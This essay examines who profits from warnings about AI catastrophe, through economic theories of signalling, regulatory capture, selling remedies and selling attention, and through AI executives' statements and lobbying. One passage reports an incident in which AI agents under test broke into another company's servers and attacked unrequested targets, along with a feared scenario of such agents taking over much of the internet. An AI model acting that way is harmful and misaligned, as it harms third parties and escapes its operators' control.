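# Who profits from warnings about AI risk

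## Who warns about AI catastrophe and what they sell

Warnings about AI catastrophe are public claims that AI could cause mass death, bring down systems that societies depend on, or end humanity. Philosophers and computer scientists have made such claims for decades. Unusually for a dangerous technology, the companies that build AI also make these claims. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Critics say these warnings make AI products sound powerful, shape laws and bring readers to news sites.

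Catastrophic risk means the chance of harm on the scale of mass deaths or the collapse of vital systems. Existential risk is its extreme end, the chance of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's future. The examples in Dnews' Greek explainer *Πώς θα μπορούσε η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη να μας αφανίσει;* show the difference. A cyberattack that paralysed power grids or banks could devastate a society but leave most people alive, while an AI system that escaped human control and released a biological weapon might kill everyone. People often quote estimates of catastrophic risk as if they measured existential risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that he saw a 25% chance of things going very badly, which is not an estimate of the chance of extinction.

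### Gain, motive and truth

A roofer comes to the door and tells a homeowner that her roof leaks. She can see from his price list that he will earn a few thousand pounds if she believes him. It is harder to know whether he came for the money, since he may have spotted a slipped tile from the street and would have told her for nothing. He could be right or wrong about the leak whatever his motive, so she has to check the attic to find out.

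Now suppose she rents the house, and the landlord, who would have to pay for the repair, tells her the roof is sound. He also has a conflict of interest, so she still needs to check the roof with the torch.

The comparison with roofers does not fully fit AI developers, because they built, and are still building, the product they warn could be catastrophic. Manufacturers seldom talk this way about their own products, so some listeners take the warnings as candid and others as unusually clever advertising.

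### Who has money at stake

Several groups stand to gain when people take AI catastrophe seriously:

- AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, for example), sell access to those models, and some sell shares in themselves to pay for the next ones.
- Security companies sell software and expertise for stopping cyberattacks, including attacks in which AI does the work.
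- Consultancies sell advice on managing AI risk, while auditors and other evaluators provide outside checks on models and on their makers' promises.
- Insurers sell cover against losses that AI might cause.
- Investors own stakes in all of these businesses and profit when others come to value them more highly.
- News media sell subscriptions, and sell their audience's attention to advertisers.
- Grant-funded safety groups, such as the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety, have little to sell, but they depend on donors who think the danger serious.

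Security companies, consultancies, auditors and insurers sell protection. Customers pay them to reduce, measure or insure a risk. Like a roofer who warns of a leak, they can profit when customers believe their warnings.

Others gain if the public dismisses the warnings. Chip makers such as Nvidia sell the processors that AI runs on, and they would sell fewer if governments capped the training of large models or tightened export rules. Amodei has backed restrictions on advanced chips going to China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Developers opposed to regulation save the cost of the tests and delays that frightened legislators might impose. Sceptical writers have books and podcasts to sell, as alarmed ones do.

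Warnings about AI risk can both help and hurt the same company financially. Anthropic gains if officials decide that powerful models need the kind of testing it already does, but loses if they decide that nobody should build such models.

### From 2015 to the summer of 2026

Warnings about AI catastrophe came before the products. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about machines that outgrow human control. In February 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. By the end of that year he had co-founded OpenAI. Richard Seymour recounts in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that fear of AI was part of the justification for starting it, along with the wish to compete with DeepMind, which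 Google had recently bought. OpenAI was a non-profit with nothing on sale, so the fear can hardly have begun as advertising. It did help with recruiting. Dnews notes that the founding missions of OpenAI and Anthropic, to develop AI while avoiding disaster, drew many employees who shared the aim.

In March 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. No laboratory did so. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) reports that the letter gathered more than 30,000 signatures. Elon Musk signed it, then launched his own AI developer, xAI, that July. Researchers who study the harms AI already does, such as biased decisions about jobs or policing, objected that the letter drew attention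 away from those harms towards speculative ones (the distraction claim). Critics were also making the commercial charge. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* had a heading for "AI panic marketing", and its first example was OpenAI's Sam Altman.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published the second text, a one-sentence statement that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and more than a hundred AI professors signed it.

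The March letter would have meant half a year of lost work for the laboratories. Their chief executives instead signed the May sentence, which committed no one to anything. Sceptics suspected publicity, or an attempt at regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the industry they are meant to restrain. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave a different reason for not wanting a pause in 2023. He wrote that researchers could not have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones available then, so the extra time would have helped little. Self-interest does not easily explain the signatures of the professors, or that of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who had just left Google so that he could speak more freely about the dangers.

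By 2026 warnings from inside the industry had become long and frequent. In January Amodei published a 20,000-word essay on the risks, "The Adolescence of Technology". Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, thought its remedies were more worth reading than its warnings. During a test that summer, OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. People on every side of the September dispute cited the incident.

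### The dispute of September 2026

On Tuesday 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human, and self-improving AI would help to build its own successors. He also wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Constantin (2026) reported in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that the post passed 150 million views within two days.

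Coxon's complaint was narrower than most retellings. He called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure it faces, but Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon did not call it fake. Coxon also said that researchers who see the danger carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop.

Coxon also told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", because he had left after four months, two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested. He still had a smaller financial motive, because he held shares in OpenAI, and a warning that made all AI look more powerful could raise their value too.

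Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), replied less than an hour and a half after Coxon's post. "Jacob is correct here", he wrote, and put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, a personal judgement for which he published no calculation. He added that he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but that it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. The second half of the post is harder to read as salesmanship, because in it he told customers and future shareholders that the company had not solved its central safety problem.

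Samuel Marks, also at Anthropic, then wrote that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's AI standards centre, had long expected AI to develop gradually and safely. According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026), he now saw a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term and said he was joining OpenAI's non-profit safety team to reduce it. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development, Fortune (2026) reported, while a senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop".

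The following weekend Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called on the industry to slow the rate at which it improves its models. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, and the Hugging Face break-in had shown agents attacking targets that nobody had asked them to attack. A more capable swarm with the same faults, he feared, could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. He ruled out a halt to training and proposed a sequence of steps instead:

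1. Each leading developer gives outside evaluators the access that an employee has, so that they can check whether the company keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for the others.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, China above all.

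Altman agreed and said that OpenAI would also let evaluators in. Musk endorsed the call but doubted that research would slow, saying that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported. The governments whose help the plan needed were less receptive. President Trump said no, because "whoever wins AI wins", and Xi Jinping spoke of a "Cold War playbook", according to the newsletter writer Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

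Three critical essays became the reference points for the other side. Seymour's, published in Jacobin on 16 September, used the scholar Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts and spreads the inflated claims of what it criticises. On this view, warning that a machine could end the world also suggests that it deserves an enormous share of the world's money. Stanciuc had described the race between companies as a trap that no single company could leave, but Seymour saw it as an excuse, because if careful people must build the dangerous thing before careless people do, the danger becomes the reason to build it.

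He also denied that the danger was real in the form Coxon described. He argued that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat has, and that talk of its "goals" only describes regularities in its output. Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026) summarizes his argument that, in the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had connected the agents to powerful tools and loosened their restrictions for the test, so the programs did what their makers had set them up to do. This argument is about whether the warnings are true. Its weak point is that Amodei's fear does not depend on machines having intentions, since a runaway network of hacking programs would do the same damage without them.

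On the same day, Paris Marx, a Canadian technology critic and podcast host, published *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*. Marx (2026) argued that stories of rogue agents and doomed civilisations win press coverage and impress investors, and that the environmental damage AI companies do is the greater threat. The day before, the news site Zeteo had run an essay by Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Zeteo invited readers to buy a subscription for full access to both pieces.

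The third essay, *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026), came out in October. Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, wrote that the risks of AI can be real and so can the rewards of a trillion-dollar share sale. A warning that a program could wipe out civilisation can also persuade an office manager that it is capable enough to handle email.

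### A pitch, a sincere fear, or both

Some people hold that the warnings are little more than a sales pitch. A column in Mint argued that public relations teams know a story about extinction spreads further than good news, and that the companies want buyers for their upcoming share listings. The columnist inferred this from the timing of the warnings and the psychology of attention, and cited no document or witness from inside a company.

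People who think the warnings are sincere can cite testimony, though it comes from current or former employees of the companies. In a post collected in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would give up his shares for a 1% better chance of survival, and that he and his colleagues were frightened and not engaged in "galaxy brained marketing". Coxon said executives soften their language for the press and sound more afraid in private, which counts against the idea that the warnings are a publicity campaign.

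The third view is that a sincere warning can also sell. Serazio holds this view, and so does Seymour, despite the headline on his essay. Seymour does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say. Karpf (2026) argues the view most sharply in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine, but finds that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic and that the concern has not been strong enough to make him delay the company's share sale.

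## Four ways a warning can pay the person who gives it

Karpf charges that Amodei can be sincere and still profit from his warnings. Long before companies sold chatbots, economists and sociologists described four ways to profit from a warning, all of which can work for someone who believes it. A warning can advertise a product, help shape the laws that govern a market, sell a remedy, or attract an audience whose attention can be sold. Bristow and colleagues list versions of most of these among the ways that talk of existential risk benefits technology and media companies. They add that it helps with hiring, because it makes the work sound important.

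### Advertising power

A company buying an AI system cannot easily tell beforehand how well it will do the company's work, and the seller usually knows more. Lacking that knowledge, Serazio's office manager takes the seller's warning that the system is dangerous as a sign that it is capable.

Economists call a message cheap talk when it costs nothing to send. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something the receiver doesn't, and a receiver who acts on the message in a way that affects them both. The receiver can learn more when the two want similar things.

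A vendor wants a sale whether or not the product is good, so its interests may differ from the customer's. If customers paid more for models whose makers called them dangerous, every vendor would use the word, including those with mediocre models, because it costs them nothing. Customers would then notice that good and bad models came with the same warning and stop paying extra. The glossary of *Signaling Games* (2007) calls this a babbling equilibrium, in which the sender's message does not depend on what the sender knows and the receiver's response does not depend on the message. Wolitzky's lecture notes, *Cheap Talk* (2024), give the vendor's situation as a standard case, in which the receiver learns nothing because the sender always wants the same response.

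Regulators might learn something from the same warning. Suppose the danger of a new model is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The developer knows the value and wants regulators to respond as though it were 0.1 higher, perhaps because strict rules would hurt its rivals more. The regulators know about this bias, so they cannot trust an exact number. Sobel and Crawford proved that the developer can credibly give only a range. With a bias of 0.1, the equation that Wolitzky derives allows two messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3".

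Regulators respond to these messages as though the danger were 0.15 or 0.65, the middle of each range. A developer whose model is at 0.3 would like a response of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it has no preference between the messages. Developers with safer models do better with the low message, and those with more dangerous models do better with the high one. If the bias reaches 0.25, regulators again learn nothing from the messages. So if Amodei had a bias like this, people might learn from his 25% estimate that he thinks the risk is serious, but they could not rely on the exact figure.

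Comparisons are easier to believe than blanket claims. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods and a buyer who wants at most one of them. The buyer should ignore a claim that both are excellent but can believe the seller about which is better, because the seller gains nothing by lying about that. In the example, an honest comparison raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. A developer that called its model more useful to hackers than to makers of biological weapons would be making this kind of comparison.

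#### When a warning costs something

A costly signal is a statement or act that is believable because it would be too expensive for someone without the claimed quality. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, explained the idea with employers who cannot see how productive an applicant is. Half of the story is in the arithmetic of his example:

- Some applicants are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2. Education does not change this.
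- A unit of education costs the less able applicants 1, in money and effort, but costs the more able ones only 0.5.
- Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and pays 1 to everyone else.
- A less able applicant who studied would keep 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so he does better to skip it and take 1.
- A more able applicant who studies keeps 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is better than 1.

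Only the able applicants study, so the employer's rule turns out to be right. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units would work. If education cost everyone the same, everyone would make the same choice and employers would learn nothing from a degree.

A warning can therefore show buyers that a product is strong only if giving it would hurt a firm with a weak product more than a firm with a strong one. Posting on X is equally easy for both. Withholding a model from sale means losing revenue, but a firm with a weak model loses less because it gives up fewer sales. Letting outsiders test the model meets Spence's condition better, since the results would embarrass a firm with a weak model.

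Withholding a model may still be good evidence that the company believes its own warning, because a company that expects disasters and lawsuits after a release loses less by holding back than one that expects neither.

Spence, Sobel and Crawford all assume that listeners consider the speaker's motives, but Serazio's office manager might not. If he is simply impressed, the warning brings in money even though he has learned nothing about the product, so the critics' argument depends on how trusting real customers are.

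Advertising by warning also has drawbacks. A hospital or bank may not want a system whose maker fears losing control of it. If the system later does harm, the victims' lawyers can use the warning to show that the maker knew of the danger. Frightened voters may ask for stricter laws or oppose a data centre in their town. Exaggeration can be expensive too, for example when investors can sue over a false statement. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* covers this situation, in which a cost of lying turns cheap talk into a costly signal.

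### Shaping the rules

People who believe a warning may ask for new laws, and a law can help the firms that have to obey it. Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) argued that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. Stigler thought established firms would often rather control who may enter their business than receive a cash subsidy, because new firms would arrive to share the cash. By his account, the US aviation regulator had not allowed one new trunk airline since its creation in 1938, and the number of licensed trucking companies was falling even though truckers filed more than 5,000 applications a year for new certificates.

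Stigler explained why voters put up with this. American oil import quotas cost the public $5 billion a year or more, but each person paid only a little, so it was not worth anyone's time to find out and object. The oil companies had much more at stake and could offer politicians votes and money.

People now associate Stigler with the phrase "regulatory capture", but he never used it in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. A ProMarket retrospective lists five weaknesses in the article, the first of which is overclaiming. Stigler did set some limits on his theory. Small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, so the smallest oil refiners received import quotas worth 11.4% of their daily needs, against 3.8% for the largest. Official procedures cause expensive delays, and powerful outsiders get a say.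 Small AI developers and safety campaigners could likewise push a law away from what the biggest companies want.

#### Bootleggers and Baptists

An industry that asks for protection from competitors gets little sympathy, so it helps if someone else asks for the same law on moral grounds. Yandle's example in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) is the American laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for the laws because they disapproved of drinking. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because they closed the bootleggers' competitors for a day. Politicians could please both groups while talking only about the Baptists' reasons.

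Sixteen years later, Yandle wrote in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* that the two groups want different things from the details of a law. Baptists might support a ban on Sunday drinking, but bootleggers would not, because they want less competition and just as much drinking. He suggested looking for rules that treat newcomers more strictly than existing firms. The 1977 US Clean Air Act, for example, required expensive scrubbers on every new coal-fired power plant, even those that burned clean coal. This pleased most environmental groups and also producers of dirty coal in the eastern states, who competed with cleaner coal from the west.

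Protecting the northern spotted owl had a similar effect on the timber company Weyerhaeuser. The company restricted logging on 320,000 acres, while the rules closed more than five million acres of federal forest to logging. Timber prices rose sharply, and Weyerhaeuser earned $86.6 million in the first quarter of 1992, 81% more than a year before. Whether the owls needed protecting did not depend on what Weyerhaeuser earned.

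In the AI debate, campaigners who fear extinction are the obvious Baptists. An AI developer that supports them might be a bootlegger, but one that gives its own warnings could be both. Yandle noticed something like this after the 1997 Kyoto climate agreement, when American corn growers defended their ethanol subsidy as a way to fight global warming. He called such groups bootleggers in Baptist costumes. He also thought that some companies seemed to have converted outright, such as Shell, which in 1998 left a coalition that opposed the agreement. Shell was then promoting natural gas, a fuel that Yandle expected to gain from the agreement at coal's expense.

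#### A rule that costs rivals more

A firm can also gain from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its rivals' costs too. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss until its rivals close. Raising rivals' costs doesn't require a period of losses, and it can be profitable even if the rivals stay in business, because they will sell less or charge more. One of the paper's examples is a compulsory product standard that shuts out competitors and costs the leading firm almost nothing.

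Suppose a law requires every AI developer to run safety tests and keep records, at a cost of $10 million a year. That is 0.02% of annual revenue for a firm that takes in $50 billion, but 50% for one that takes in $20 million. The large firm recovers the money if it can raise its prices by 0.02% without losing customers. It might also gain customers from small firms that close. If one $20 million firm closes and all its customers move to the large firm, the large firm must keep more than half of the new revenue as profit to come out ahead. If ten such firms close, it must keep more than 5%.

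Under Salop and Scheffman's more general condition, a rule pays the leading firm if it raises the price the firm can get for its current output by more than it raises the firm's average cost. That price depends on the demand left after smaller rivals have sold all they want to. The $10 million does not grow with sales, so it would not raise a small firm's cost of serving each extra customer. It helps the leader mainly by making small firms close or stopping new ones from starting. Survivors may profit from the higher prices. *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* notes that Salop and Scheffman found smaller firms' profits could fall or rise.

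The leading firm would still oppose the rule in several situations:

- **Its costs grow with its size.** A compulsory delay that cost it 2% of its sales would cost $1 billion, a hundred times as much as the tests. If the law exempted small developers, they would gain an advantage.
- **Its main rivals are also large.** A rival earning $40 billion would hardly notice $10 million either.
- **Customers can go elsewhere.** If they could switch to foreign models outside the law's reach, the firm could not raise its prices.
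- **It expects the law to grow.** Yandle warned that technology can change until firms find themselves trapped by rules that once protected them. A testing requirement could also become a limit on what a company may build.

Critics of AI developers were making this argument by 2023. In The Conversation that year, Michael Timothy Bennett noted that Altman had suggested licences for companies trusted to train AI models. Emad Mostaque, who ran the smaller developer Stability AI, said licences "are a kinda moat", meaning they protect a business from competitors. Bristow and colleagues record a different suspicion, that companies ask for rules against future superintelligence to avoid rules about copyright or surveillance now. Companies would gain this way only if the rules they proposed were weak or far off.

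A law that helps large firms may also be a good law. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) reports the economist Sam Peltzman's point that large drug companies can more easily afford to prove that their medicines are safe and effective. The requirement puts smaller companies at a disadvantage, but patients may still be better off with it. To find out whether self-interest explains a company's position, one would need to compare the details of the laws it supports with those of the laws it fights.

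### Selling the remedy

People who sell protection against a risk profit most directly from warnings about it, and their customers often cannot find out whether they needed the protection.

*Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term credence good for products of this kind, whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using them. By contrast, people know what they are getting when they buy petrol, can inspect clothes before paying, and find out about a wine by drinking it. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* (2001) gives the example of a mechanic who replaces brake shoes too early. The new ones work just as well as if the old ones had been faulty, so the driver never learns that she wasted her money.

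The trouble arises when one expert both diagnoses the problem and sells the solution. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) note in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* that the customer still worries after paying the bill, because the expert may have sold an unnecessary treatment or charged for work that nobody did. The expert may also have done too little, which matters for AI because an auditor could please a developer with a quick and lenient inspection.

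The homeowner in the roofer's story could look in her attic, but a company that buys software against AI-run cyberattacks and then goes a year without a breach doesn't know whether the software worked or nobody attacked. Audits meant to prevent an AI catastrophe are even harder to judge, because there have been no such catastrophes to show how often an audit prevents one.

Liability can help keep experts honest. In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, an experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter, people played sellers and customers under different rules. Making sellers responsible for solving the customer's problem improved results a good deal, while letting customers verify which treatment they had received made little difference. Liability would probably do little to keep sellers of protection against extinction honest, because nobody would be left to sue if it failed.

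#### Fear, uncertainty and doubt

A seller can use fear, uncertainty and doubt (FUD) to sell a product without showing that the buyer has a problem. The phrase became common in the computer industry in the 1970s, when Gene Amdahl, who had left IBM to start a rival company, accused IBM's sales staff of using FUD on customers considering his machines. A manager who bought the unfamiliar product would have to answer for it if anything went wrong. Today a salesman can ask a manager how she would explain to her board that she had no defence against rogue AI. He can make the sale without showing that an attack is likely, because she would be blamed if one happened.

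In *Risk Society*, first published in German in 1986, the sociologist Ulrich Beck argued that industrial economies produce risks such as pollution and radiation along with their goods, and can then sell protection against them. Hunger ends when people have eaten, but Beck called the risks of modern civilisation "a bottomless barrel of demands". People can always be a little safer, and many modern risks are invisible without experts, so a new measurement or a stricter safety standard can create new customers. The industry that created a risk can treat its symptoms without removing the cause.

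Beck's argument fits AI in one respect. A developer can sell a model that finds weaknesses in software, then sell access to a better model to defend against people who use the first. But demand for protection has limits, because customers have budgets and lose interest in dangers that never arrive. Some dangers are also too large to sell protection against. An insurer cannot pay claims after human extinction, and a security company that said a rogue AI could not be stopped would give customers a reason not to buy its product. Sellers of protection should therefore prefer to warn of frightening but treatable dangers, such as AI-run hacking, and say less about extinction.

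Sellers of protection can also lose money when they are wrong. A customer who suffers an attack after buying protection may sue or leave. An insurer that overestimates a risk will set its price too high and lose business to cheaper competitors, while one that underestimates it will have to pay more in claims than it expected. An insurer's price is therefore a better guide to the risk than a consultant's brochure, at least for losses small enough to insure.

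### Selling attention

News organisations can profit from a warning without selling any AI or protection, if it brings in readers. In a well-known economic model of the demand for news, the most frightening story does not necessarily attract the most readers. The model, from Sendhil Mullainathan and Andrei Shleifer's *The Market for News* (2005), assumes that readers enjoy seeing their beliefs confirmed but also dislike slanted reporting. A newspaper that wants to please them prints something between the evidence and what they already think.

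Suppose the evidence puts some AI danger at 20 on a scale of 100, and a newspaper's readers believe it is 60. If they care equally about accuracy and having their beliefs confirmed, the newspaper does best by reporting 40. A newspaper whose readers believe the danger is 0 would report 10 from the same evidence. In the model, the slant equals the gap between the readers' belief and the evidence, multiplied by the share of their concern that goes to confirmation rather than accuracy (here one half).

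Competition between news outlets does not necessarily reduce slant. Mullainathan and Shleifer found that when readers all share a belief, two competing newspapers cut their prices but keep slanting towards that belief. When readers disagree, each paper serves one side and becomes more extreme, although someone who reads both can get a fairer picture. By this reasoning, worried readers should get alarming AI coverage and sceptical readers should get dismissive coverage. Zeteo does not fit this pattern neatly, since it sold Soares's warning and Marx's criticism of such warnings to the same subscribers.

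An explanation of why alarm would beat reassurance in general also has to assume that readers of all opinions pay more attention to threats. Bristow and colleagues suggest that media companies gain from existential risk because dramatic stories attract more engagement and because many people think pessimists sound more intelligent than optimists. Headline tests can measure whether frightening headlines win more readers.

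A news organisation can lose subscribers who find the coverage exhausting or stop trusting it, and advertisers may not want to appear beside a story about the end of the world. But it usually faces little legal risk for reporting someone else's forecast, and stricter AI laws would not constrain it as they would a developer. A warning about the next decade also won't be proved wrong soon, so a bad one will harm the organisation slowly, if at all.

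Each mechanism makes predictions that could turn out to be false:

| Mechanism | What it predicts | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising power | Customers or investors value a product more after its maker calls it dangerous than after an ordinary claim that it performs well. | Customers delay or cancel purchases after a warning, or ignore it once they have test results. |
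| Shaping rules | Leading firms support rules that weigh more heavily on small rivals and newcomers, and oppose rules whose costs grow with size. | A leading firm works for a rule that costs it more than its rivals. |
| Selling the remedy | Sellers report more danger than equally informed experts with nothing to sell, especially danger that their products treat. | Sellers' estimates match independent ones, or sellers often tell customers that they need nothing. |
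| Selling attention | Outlets publish more alarming stories when those stories bring in more readers or subscribers. | Alarming stories attract no extra readers, and outlets publish them just as often. |

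## What AI companies said and what they lobbied for

If talk of catastrophe helped to sell AI, one would expect the companies that earn the most from AI to talk about catastrophe the most. This is easy to check, because executives often speak to journalists, shareholders and legislators. Lobbying records are less complete, but they show which rules a company has tried to get, weaken or stop.

### The bosses who dismissed the danger

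By late 2024, two years after ChatGPT came out, nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms. Nvidia's market value had grown from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion. Of the people then running the giant technology firms, only Elon Musk, who heads Tesla as well as xAI, had said outright that AI might end humanity.

The others mostly dismissed the idea. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told WIRED in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AI reaching human level, although his chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had just signed the one-sentence statement on extinction risk. Jeff Bezos of Amazon had called fear of an AI overlord overhyped. When a television interviewer raised extinction, Apple's Tim Cook called for regulation but did not address the risk itself. Jensen Huang of Nvidia told a New Yorker writer that AI was no different from how microwaves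 work. Google's Sundar Pichai came closest to Musk's view, saying on American television in 2023 that humanity could at some point lose control of the technology.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2016 that fears of an AI takeover were "more hysterical" than valid. Two years earlier, according to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, he had invited Elon Musk to a meeting, hoping to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because he did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world. Outsiders rarely see an executive's commercial reasoning about these warnings, and here Zuckerberg expected them to cost him money.

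All this is evidence against the idea that fear of AI helps the whole industry, but weaker evidence against the idea that it helps OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta makes money from advertising and Apple from phones, so neither needs an alarming story about AI. Such a story may be useful to a young company that needs billions of dollars to train a model it hasn't built yet.

The giants' leaders have since changed their emphasis, though not all in the same direction. In a July 2025 letter on "personal superintelligence", Zuckerberg conceded that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about which models it gave away. At Davos in January 2026, Nadella worried that the public would stop letting AI companies use scarce energy unless the technology benefited people. Huang, by contrast, complained on a podcast the same month that stories about the end of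 the world scared people out of investing in AI, and he questioned the motives of companies that ask governments to regulate them. He has a conflict of interest too, because investment in AI pays for Nvidia's chips.

### How Altman and Amodei changed their tone

Altman's gloomiest statements about AI came before OpenAI had anything to sell. In June 2015, while he was setting up the company, he said that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies". He signed the one-sentence statement on extinction risk in May 2023, but that November, a year after ChatGPT's release, he said he didn't think we were all going to go extinct. In "The Intelligence Age", a blog post from September 2024, the only drawback he named was disruption to the job market. By then OpenAI had customers and investors to reassure and regulators to worry about. He may also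 have become less afraid after seeing how ChatGPT behaved.

Amodei seemed to follow the same course at first. In July 2023 he told US senators that AI systems able to "create large-scale destruction" could exist as soon as 2025, as TIME's *Inside Anthropic* recounts. In October 2024 he published "Machines of Loving Grace", a 14,000-word essay on how well AI could turn out, partly to answer his reputation as a doomer. But in 2025 he returned to warnings. He predicted that AI could soon eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and called for tighter controls on chip exports to China, which drew a public rebuke from Huang. In Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025), he said he had wanted to say such things "more forcefully, more publicly" as powerful AI came closer.

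In January 2026, Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) summed up as a warning of civilisation-level damage. The essay also attacked "doomerism", by which Amodei meant treating AI risk in a quasi-religious way, and complained that some of the least sensible voices had risen to the top in 2023 and 2024. This position suits a company that wants customers to take the risk seriously and still buy the product, though many people with nothing to sell hold it too.

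Growth did not soften Amodei's warnings for long. They grew louder as Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $1.4 billion in March 2025 to nearly $4.5 billion in July. A critic can point out that Anthropic was raising money and heading for a stock market listing. Amodei's explanation is that the models were getting more powerful. The timing does not show which explanation is right, because a more capable model brings in more revenue, attracts more investors and is also more dangerous.

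Amodei describes one commercial benefit of a safety reputation, which is that it helps Anthropic recruit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, and that many joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. He asks recruits to tell this to the companies they turned down, which then become interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) thought it probable that a good safety reputation attracts both talent and customers, but they did not measure the effect.

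### Licences in Washington, exemptions in Brussels

On 16 May 2023 Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should create an agency to license AI systems above a certain level of capability, with the power to revoke licences. Critics said this would shield established AI companies from competition, and OpenAI's lobbying in Europe soon gave them further grounds for criticism.

The European Union was then drafting its AI Act, which puts the heaviest duties on uses of AI that it classes as high-risk. Some drafts would have placed general-purpose models in that class. In June 2023 the journalist Billy Perrigo reported that OpenAI had opposed this in a paper it sent to officials in 2022. His source was documents that the European Commission had released under freedom-of-information rules. OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system by itself, though people could put it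 to high-risk uses. The text that the European Parliament approved that June left general-purpose models out of the high-risk class and gave their makers lighter duties. In May, Altman had said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, but he soon withdrew the remark.

OpenAI's European paper and Altman's Senate testimony are weaker evidence of hypocrisy than people often claim. OpenAI sent the paper before ChatGPT existed and about eight months before Altman testified. A person could also sincerely believe that GPT-3 was harmless and that some later model would not be. Still, the combination suited OpenAI. European rules would have raised the cost of what it was selling at the time, while an American licence would have applied mainly to future models, including those of companies trying to catch up.

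Two years later, Altman had dropped the licensing idea. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before companies released powerful AI would be "disastrous" for America's lead. If he had proposed licences to shut out competitors, he gave up just as they were multiplying. He may instead have proposed them out of fear that later faded or was outweighed by worry about the race with China.

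### California, New York and Congress

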